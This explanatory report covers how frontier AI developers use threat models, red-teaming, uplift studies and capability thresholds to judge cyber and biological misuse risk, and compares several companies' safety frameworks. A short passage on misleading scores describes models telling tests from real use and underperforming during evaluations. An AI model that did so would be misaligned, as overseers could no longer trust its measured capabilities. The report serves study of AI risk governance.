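# How Frontier AI Developers Assess Cyber and Biological Misuse: Shared Threat Modelling, Red-Teaming and Capability Evaluations

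## What are threat modelling, red-teaming and capability evaluations?

Threat modelling, red-teaming and capability evaluation are methods for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do serious harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, use all three, mostly before they release a model. They concentrate on a few dangers, which for most developers include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

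A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, with what resources and with what result. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain, such as finding flaws in software. Red-teaming is open-ended probing, in which people or automated systems try to make a model or its safeguards fail.

Analysts first write a threat model, which identifies the harms to worry about. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says it will need stronger safeguards or further assessment. Evaluators measure the AI model against this threshold, and red-teamers look for whatever the evaluators missed. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model and with what protections. In practice, several kinds of test often run at once, and an unexpected result can lead analysts to revisit the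 threat model.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out which risks the developer tracks, the thresholds it has set, how it will test models against them, and which safeguards must follow when a model reaches a threshold. The research organisation METR compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that most also cover protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the conditions for halting a release, and internal oversight.

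### A novice plans a cyberattack

Suppose someone with no computer security training has access to a capable chatbot and wants to break into a company's network and wreck it.

Developers build the threat model first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how its members do this in its February 2026 report on cyber risk, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Analysts typically start from the worst outcomes, drawing on past disasters such as the NotPetya malware, then specify an actor, a target and a "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker has to complete. The novice might have to choose a target, find a way in, obtain malicious software and spread from the first machine to the rest of the network. Analysts also write down their assumptions, such as the novice's tools and money and the quality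 of the target's defences. A threat scenario is one concrete case, with a named type of actor, a path and an outcome.

Developers care about bottlenecks, the steps that usually stop an attacker, because help with one can make an attack far more likely to succeed than help with an easier step. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attack has four independent steps, and that a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of three of them and a 1% chance of completing the fourth. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.7% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01). A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to about 0.8%, while a model that gets the novice through the hard step half the time raises it to about 36%.

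*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to biological weapons, points out, however, that attackers can sometimes switch to another route at the same stage. When they can, a bottleneck on one route protects less than the multiplication suggests.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds are converging on two questions: whether a model significantly enables people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether an AI system can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The novice falls under the first. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their judgement. People inside the company therefore have to debate whether the test results satisfy the wording of the policy.

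Evaluators get those results by turning the bottlenecks into tasks. They test whether the model can help plan an attack, find a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), write complex malware, or move from one compromised machine to the next. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark, take the fewest resources to run. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to solve a security puzzle in an isolated environment, for example by breaking into a deliberately weak machine. A larger test uses a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must string many steps together.

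Developers don't need to run every evaluation on every model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a rough order of escalation. If a new model is plainly weaker than an older one already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. If the comparison isn't enough, evaluators test the specific bottlenecks in the threat scenario. If the model seems able to clear all of them, evaluators may simulate a large part of the scenario, for instance by having novices attempt the task with and without the model. These simulations give the most direct evidence but cost by far the most.

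Red-teaming can reveal abilities that an evaluation doesn't test. Suppose a model scores poorly on writing malware, but a security expert who spends a week with it discovers that it is very good at explaining why somebody else's program doesn't work. No task in the evaluation covered that ability, which might be more useful to a novice. The finding can then become a standard test for the next model. In a case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, Anthropic describes doing this for biology, with outside experts who helped define the threat models and the barriers to harm, probed the model at length, and supplied the insights from which the company built repeatable measurements.

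A red team's failure to find flaws is only weak evidence that none exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cautions that red teams often miss flaws, especially when testers have limited access or resources, and that the results depend on the team's members, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

The developer then decides whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards, restrict access, test further, or stop. The Frontier Model Forum advises against basing this decision on any single evaluation, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a forthcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is the upper of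 the two capability levels in its framework. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers reached a similar conclusion about biology in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards as a precaution. These companies acted because they could not show that their models were below a threshold, although they had not shown that the models had crossed it.

### Help compared with what?

Developers want to know a model's uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with it compared with the same person using other resources, such as a search engine. Those other resources are the baseline. If a chatbot only repeats what a novice could have found in ten minutes of searching, it adds almost nothing to the danger, however alarming its text looks.

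An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people beyond the tools they already have. In the version outlined in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, one group uses the model, a control group uses only web search, and both attempt the same task. The gap between their results estimates the uplift. Without a control group, evaluators could mistake good results for uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a large study in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse under controlled conditions. Some of the plans they made with a model's help earned ratings equivalent to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

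The choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as significantly increasing risk. According to METR, OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Such baselines capture gains that accumulate across models. If the control group could use last year's chatbot, each new model might add only a little, and a series of small additions could greatly increase what novices can do without any one model counting as significant. However, a baseline fixed in 2021 becomes less useful over time for estimating what withholding one particular model would achieve, since the novice could use a rival's. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

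### How a score can mislead

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. A model that fails a hacking puzzle with one attempt and no tools may succeed when given a command line, a program that lets it check its work and try again, and more computing time. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had recorded. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what a plausible attacker could manage, and leaving a margin, because users keep finding better techniques after a model comes out.

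A model may also perform below its ability during an evaluation. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in the two. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in measured biological uplift with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The dip might instead reflect a real limit on what the model could do.

Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. It occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, or material about them, so the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. Capture-the-flag exercises are prone to this because many old challenges are online with their solutions.

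A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If last year's model scored 97% and this year's scores 98%, the true gap in capability could be small or enormous. A saturated test also no longer provides reassurance. A low score on an easy test is decent evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score shows only that evaluators need a harder test. Harder tests tend to be slower and more expensive.

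### Before and after safeguards

If the chatbot refuses to help the novice, a safeguard worked on that occasion, but the refusal doesn't show what the model could have told him. Developers therefore run two kinds of test. The first, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a maximal capability evaluation, looks for the upper limit of a model's ability before safeguards are added. The second, a safeguard evaluation, measures how much harmful help the model still gives once they are in place.

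To measure capability, some developers keep versions of a model that rarely refuse. The Frontier Model Forum argues that even attackers with few resources can get around refusals or train them away, so testing the public version would understate what they could do with the model. A model can show dangerous capabilities and still be fit for release if its safeguards perform well in testing. But if someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the safeguards may no longer be in place, and the capability result becomes the relevant one. Developers often test again shortly before release, because late rounds of training can change what a model can do.

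In cybersecurity, dual use is the obstacle to the simpler option of removing dangerous abilities altogether, because the same ability serves both harmful and legitimate ends. An attacker and a defender look for the same flaw, one to exploit it and the other to fix it. A novice attacker and a student might ask the same question, word for word, about how a piece of malware spreads. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow defensive tools and weaken security. Biology has the same difficulty, since some abilities that could assist a weapons maker are also useful in medical research.

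### Why cyber and biology?

Developers don't set capability thresholds for most of the ways people can misuse a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the 2025 revision of OpenAI's published framework covers only capabilities whose danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria.

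The case for severity is straightforward, because an engineered disease or an attack on critical infrastructure could do great harm. There are plausible actors for cyber misuse, since criminals and state-linked groups already attack computers and use AI to help them. In biology, the argument relies more on a projection that a model could supply expertise that would-be attackers are now held back by lacking. I think many readers will be somewhat suspicious of the requirement that a danger be measurable, because it ties the choice of risks partly to what developers know how to test.

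Evaluators measure cyber and biological misuse very differently. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so evaluators can build a target, let the model attack it and count how often it succeeds, without harming anyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* singles out one cyber range, TLO, as covering the full kill chain and measuring the probability of success directly, and finds that no single biological test does the same. The main weakness of cyber ranges is that they often contain no defenders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) reports that models given explicit instructions and network access have carried out multistep attacks on undefended ranges, but cannot yet complete a whole attack independently against a well-defended target.

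Making a biological weapon, by contrast, requires handling living material in a laboratory, which evaluators cannot responsibly rehearse. Besides the danger, Bengio and colleagues note that researchers risk breaching national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer the real risk from the results. This is difficult even when the experiment goes well because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, a study gives its participants a laboratory, the materials and a clearly stated goal, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain for himself.

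## What do the developers' frameworks have in common, and where do they differ?

Developers agree more on what a frontier safety framework should contain than on what would make a model dangerous. METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve published frameworks, by Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven (all but Naver) describe how they will protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, the fewest for any of the nine elements METR counted. Those seven are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and G42, which is based in Abu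 Dhabi.

METR counted only whether an element was present, which is a lenient test. Cohere is one of the twelve with deployment safeguards, but its framework covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and it sets no capability threshold. A company can also promise safeguards without saying how well they have to work, which was one complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy. The commentary approved of the new structure but argued that, with no stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

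When METR compared the six Forum members' frameworks, all of them covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also included radiological and nuclear weapons. Every member except Meta tracked the risk that AI would automate AI research. Google DeepMind also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

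### Biology: help for people without expertise

A company can base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It can also use an unacceptable probability of harm, which is what people care about but nobody can estimate reliably. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which fall between the two. Meta prefers outcome-based thresholds, starting with a catastrophe and assessing how much the model would help bring it about.

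According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which records its members' wording as of May 2025, every member asks whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum adds that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory, so it recommends using this threshold mainly to trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards.

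The table below condenses the six companies' wording. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's entry comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. The Amazon, Meta and Microsoft entries follow the Forum's and METR's 2025 comparisons.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What the help must achieve | Compared with |
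|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" in reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | (a) People with a basic technical background; (b) a well-resourced team | (a) "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential; (b) stand in for the rare specialist needed for a novel one | (a) Not stated; (b) the best AI models of 2023 |
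| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | (a) Small cells of low or moderate skill; (b) skilled, well-resourced groups | (a) Success at complex chemical and biological work; (b) high-impact or novel biological agents | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people and experts at "high"; low-skilled people and experts at "critical" | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a threat; at "critical", much lower barriers for the low-skilled, or a highly dangerous novel threat from an expert | Not stated |
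| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant background at "high"; experts at "critical" | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat; at "critical", a highly dangerous novel threat, or a model that completes the whole process without people | At "high", tools available in 2021 |

In biology, each company worries about an attacker who couldn't have succeeded without a model's help, but they describe that attacker differently. Anthropic's description covers people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI's novice also has some relevant background. Google DeepMind defines its attacker by resources, not skill, so a wealthy amateur would fit OpenAI's description better than Google DeepMind's.

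The companies' thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's "high" level requires only that a novice can create a known threat, while Amazon's and Anthropic's thresholds also include deploying it. If a model helped greatly with production but not with any later stage, OpenAI would have the clearest grounds for declaring a threshold crossed.

The companies also use different words for how much help a model must give, requiring it to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum warns that such undefined words make comparisons between companies difficult. Anthropic (2026) wrote, when announcing the third version of its policy, that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that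 the risk was high. A more precise word might have helped a little, but the larger problem was that the evidence was inconclusive under any reasonable reading of the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, is a partial exception to the vagueness. A model meets it if a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a footnote suggests "hundreds"). The threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. This description is specific enough to give experts a common standard, though they could still disagree about whether a model meets it.

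### The year on the baseline

The frameworks' baselines differ by more than their wording suggests. In an invented example, a beginner completes a difficult task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 6% with those of 2023, 15% with everything publicly available today, and 18% with a new model. The new model adds 16 percentage points against the 2021 tools, 12 against the 2023 tools, and 3 against today's. OpenAI, which uses the 2021 baseline, could reasonably call the improvement meaningful, while Amazon, which compares against today's tools, could find nothing material in the same experiment.

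Anthropic used to measure help for beginners against the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year. In version 3.4 of its framework, it states no baseline for beginners and keeps a 2023 baseline only for novel weapons, where it compares against a world with that year's best AI models. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because the models of 2023 could already answer many scientific questions and the public tools of 2021 mostly could not.

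Developers can reasonably compare a new model with the tools available in a fixed year or with those available today. The first comparison measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world since that year, and the second measures how much more dangerous this one release would make it. Readers who see two companies report "no significant uplift" need to know which comparison each company made.

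Meta makes the second question even stricter. It lists threat scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company commits to stopping development. Taken literally, "uniquely" means that a model wouldn't reach this critical level if attackers could carry out the scenario with a competitor's model. Such a model could still count as high-risk, because Meta's lower levels, "moderate" and "high", depend on how much a model helps towards a scenario.

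Outcome thresholds have the advantage of keeping the tester focused on the harm. A capability threshold requires a separate argument that the ability leads to a disaster. The Forum cautions that complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write. If Meta's analysts failed to imagine a danger, no outcome threshold would cover it, though a broadly worded capability threshold might.

Google DeepMind has moved somewhat closer to measuring risk directly. In the version of its framework that the Forum quoted in May 2025, it asked whether a model could significantly assist a low-resourced actor and substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. By December it was asking about "expected harm", which usually means the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Expected harm is closer to what matters but much harder to test, because no biology test can give the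 probability of an attack.

### Cyber: two agreed questions, loosely agreed

In cyber, the members' agreement covers both help for people with limited expertise and attacks that an AI system carries out alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) contains the wording. Full automation matters separately because a human attacker gets tired and can only do so much at once, whereas an autonomous system could attack many targets at the same time, around the clock.

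The wording in the next table was current in January 2026, apart from the note on Anthropic's later version. The last two columns compare that wording with the Forum's two questions.

| Company | Threshold, condensed | Names a less skilled attacker? | Names a fully automated attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person find new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Yes | In part |
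| Anthropic | Version 2.2: significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Version 3.4: no cyber threshold | No | In part |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No | No |
| Meta | Automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through scaled fraud | No | Yes |
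| Microsoft | "High": meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in highly disruptive attacks. "Critical": the same for a low-skilled person exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel attacks on hardened targets by well-resourced experts | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | "High": removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. "Critical": unaided zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal | No | Yes |

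The frameworks agree less about cyber misuse than about biological misuse. Only Amazon and Microsoft name a less skilled attacker, and Amazon's has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, which is more than a novice would have. Only Meta and OpenAI plainly describe an attack that a model conducts from beginning to end. The other companies may well be concerned about both dangers, and a broad threshold like Google DeepMind's could cover either. But the Forum's consensus describes the companies' shared concerns better than it describes the text of their policies.

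The companies agree more on previously unknown vulnerabilities. All except Google DeepMind mention discovering or exploiting them, and the Forum calls this a major marker because the model has gone beyond reusing known weaknesses.

Five companies could honestly run the same test and publish different conclusions, because their thresholds use different criteria. If testers found that a model helped a computer science graduate discover a serious new flaw in popular software and automate an attack on it, the result would fit Amazon's threshold almost exactly. Meta would need to know whether the model found the flaw automatically and whether the exploit worked reliably before anyone could issue a patch. Microsoft would have to decide how skilled the graduate was and how disruptive the attack would be. OpenAI would have to decide how much of the work the model had automated and whether the flaw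 was "operationally relevant". Google DeepMind would need to estimate the harm that all such users might do.

Thresholds also leave room for disagreement about the target's defences. OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets from "hardened" ones, and Meta refers to a network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication enabled. The Forum finds little consensus on what counts as best practice in security. Meta's two examples are useful because an evaluator can at least build a test network that has both.

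### The missing expert attacker

The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that cyber frameworks generally lack a threshold for how much a model could help highly skilled attackers known as advanced persistent threats. These are well-funded groups that often work for a state. The Forum suggests that they may gain less from AI immediately and may pay more attention to international norms, but it accepts that they could do great harm.

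Microsoft is the exception, because its "critical" level includes well-resourced experts who use a model to attack hardened targets in new ways. The gap is much smaller in biology, where Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have a level for skilled people developing something worse than they could before.

Thresholds for autonomous attacks fill part of the gap, because a system that can break into a hardened network alone can do so for a government as well as for a novice. They would not cover a model that made an expert team several times faster but still needed the team. OpenAI's language about removing bottlenecks to scale might cover this, as might the word "enhance" in Anthropic's old text. Such a model is hard to classify under the other frameworks.

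The Forum leaves open the related question of how to add up small amounts of help to many attackers. A model might enable one group to carry out an enormous attack, or thousands of beginners to carry out modest ones that together overwhelm defenders. Most thresholds describe a single attacker, and an evaluator who tests one attacker at a time would mostly miss the danger from many smaller attacks.

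### Anthropic takes cyber out of its policy

On 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum published its cyber report, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten version 3.0 that left out cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons. This made one of the six entries in the report's table out of date. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, but has not restored a cyber threshold.

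Anthropic removed less than the Forum's table implied, because the Forum had counted cyber operations as a threshold when Anthropic was still studying them. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy. Anthropic had listed them as a capability under "active assessment". An earlier commentary, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes the company as writing in 2024 that these capabilities "require significant investigation".

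The third version has a different structure from its predecessors. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold required a specified set of safeguards, and Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't supply them. The new policy is organised around four thresholds:

- help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- help for well-resourced teams in making novel ones
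- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they could carry out sabotage
- automated research and development in key domains, above all in AI itself

For each of these, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weapons within the reach of people with basic training, for example, it commits to maintaining its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and red-teaming. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that its products, or the theft of its model weights, won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

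The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the trust that oversees the company requests it, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

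Anthropic's main explanation for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If it paused and less careful companies did not, the world might become more dangerous and Anthropic might lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives another reason in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged the company to stop or slow down, so its staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think they reached unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

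Neither explanation is about cyber. The closest the policy comes is a remark in its introduction that Anthropic wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Williams and Freund guess that the company may have come to think a cyberattack is unlikely to do that much damage. That position would be coherent, but anyone who holds it has to explain why simultaneous attacks on power, water and payment systems wouldn't qualify, and the policy contains no such explanation.

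The sharpest objection comes from a blog commentary on the company's own later assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary points out that offensive cyber has no chapter, rating or threshold in the assessment, yet accounts for more of the changes in it than any other subject. Cyber comes up in the misalignment rating, the sections on monitoring and securing model weights, a decision about retaining data, and the lists of incidents. The immediate cause was a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. It is difficult to argue that cyber risk is outside the scope of the company's policy when it keeps changing the conclusions the company reaches under that policy.

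Anthropic still tests for cyber risk and acts on it. In April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, and gave cyber its own chapter in the system card, the document that reports the model's test results. But *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, an online discussion, quotes the company as saying that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Outsiders therefore couldn't have predicted the decision from the policy, or used the policy to object if the company had decided otherwise, though some will find it reassuring that Anthropic acted without a rule.

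Anthropic still covers cyber in a separate document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic set out how it would comply with a new state law on frontier AI. In its summary of the resulting Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic lists cyber offence first among the risks covered, ahead of CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and explains that it grades a model's capabilities in tiers. Cyber was therefore already in the legal document when Anthropic removed it from the voluntary policy. Oddly, Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, yet the tiers for cyber are in the compliance document.

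The wider objections to version 3 concern the pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments, without copying its new reports. They still mildly favoured the change, because an earlier escape clause had already made the promise conditional and they preferred honesty about that. Version 3.4 keeps two conditional promises to delay, one for when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and one for when all its competitors have strong safety measures. METR listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, but it based this on version 2.2 and would have to decide whether the two promises in version 3.4 still qualify.

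### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI also has separate documents for its own policy and for legal requirements, but the two match on cyber. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated on 15 April 2025, contains the "high" and "critical" levels in the tables above. On 28 May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

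In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top two of three tiers repeat the old "high" and "critical" levels almost word for word, for both cyber and biology, including the 2021 baseline. However, the middle cyber tier adds a requirement of "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI now specifies the attacker it has in mind as a small organization rather than a lone beginner, which differs somewhat from the Forum's first question about people with limited expertise.

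The new document also has a wider scope, covering radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Preparedness Framework does not track, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and its CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy, which refers to destabilising global systems, seems to set a far higher threshold. An attack that shut down a few hospitals and cost $2 billion would be severe under OpenAI's definition but probably not catastrophic under Anthropic's.

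### Outside the Forum

xAI, which is not a Forum member, takes nearly the opposite approach to vagueness. Its Risk Management Framework divides the dangers into malicious use, which includes CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as does Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software, while most developers use verbal descriptions and judgement.

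With a numerical threshold, anyone can see whether a score is above or below it, but the score depends on how thoroughly the developer tests the model. A developer can stay under the threshold by testing poorly. METR did not find a commitment to full elicitation or a schedule for evaluations in xAI's framework. xAI also describes the thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize", so it has not committed to using them.

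None of METR's twelve companies is Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are all absent, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework when it signed the international commitments of May 2024. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot compare a company's test results with a stated threshold or know which results would lead it to add safeguards.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. The framework's red line marks a level of risk that the two organisations consider intolerable, and its yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching it. A developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring if it is below the yellow line. The developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment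 if the model is between the lines, and suspend development or deployment if it is beyond the red line. These tiers closely resemble Microsoft's and OpenAI's thresholds. The framework may not affect what China's leading companies release, because the laboratory doesn't run them.

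## Why did the developers converge?

In September 2023 only one AI developer had a frontier safety framework. By March 2025 twelve did, including direct competitors. The developers copied one another, made a public promise with a deadline and worked through shared institutions. Legislators later wrote parts of the result into law. The dates help separate these causes, since a law that took effect in 2026 can't explain a policy published in 2024.

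### Copying the first framework

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. In August 2024 METR compared these two policies with Google DeepMind's and found the same design in all three.

Williams and Freund write that many later companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They don't trace who borrowed what, but the claim has some support because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all described an attacker with some technical background. This resemblance doesn't prove copying, since the companies may also have consulted the same small group of specialists.

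Anthropic removed cyber from its policy in February 2026, which provided a rough test of whether other developers still follow its example. OpenAI kept its own cyber thresholds when it wrote a second framework three months later. This is one company over a short period, but it suggests that imitation better explains how the frameworks began than why they persist.

### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring severe risks and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or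 system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies have signed since.

The deadline seems to have worked, at least for most of the signatories. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three policies, and by March 2025, just after the French summit, METR counted twelve. Seven of the nine newcomers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) had signed at Seoul. METR's December 2025 list contained the same twelve names, so the growth stopped after the deadline. If developers had gradually imitated one another, new policies would probably have appeared more steadily. Six of the original sixteen signatories were still missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

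The Seoul commitments explain why the frameworks exist much better than they explain what the frameworks cover. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, but they could choose which risks to cover and where to set the thresholds. Cohere was able to sign and then publish a framework about malware and discriminatory outputs. The companies that chose biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks must have had other reasons, and the three earlier frameworks are the most obvious source.

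The promise to stop has also proved weaker than it sounded. Anthropic signed it at Seoul, but under a 2026 policy the company may continue if less careful rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the promise.

### Working groups, shared secrets and shared tests

The Frontier Model Forum began work in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. According to the Forum, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. Agreement is one of the Forum's explicit aims. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* describes a working group that develops shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards, and common approaches to thresholds. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* sets the same goals for cyber.

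The biology group published its first paper in December 2024, before the cyber group's brief on managing risk in February 2026. Members' thresholds agree more closely in biology than in cyber, as one would expect if the groups' work influenced them. But all six members had published frameworks by March 2025, a month before the Frontier Model Forum launched its series of technical reports on how to implement them. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) claims "a key role in pioneering" the frameworks. Private discussions may have shaped the members' drafts, but on the public record METR and Anthropic have a stronger claim to that role.

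The members also exchange information that they don't publish. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says took a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. It covers flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats, and worrying capabilities. Sharing is voluntary. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share. Since the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one company has changed another's tests.

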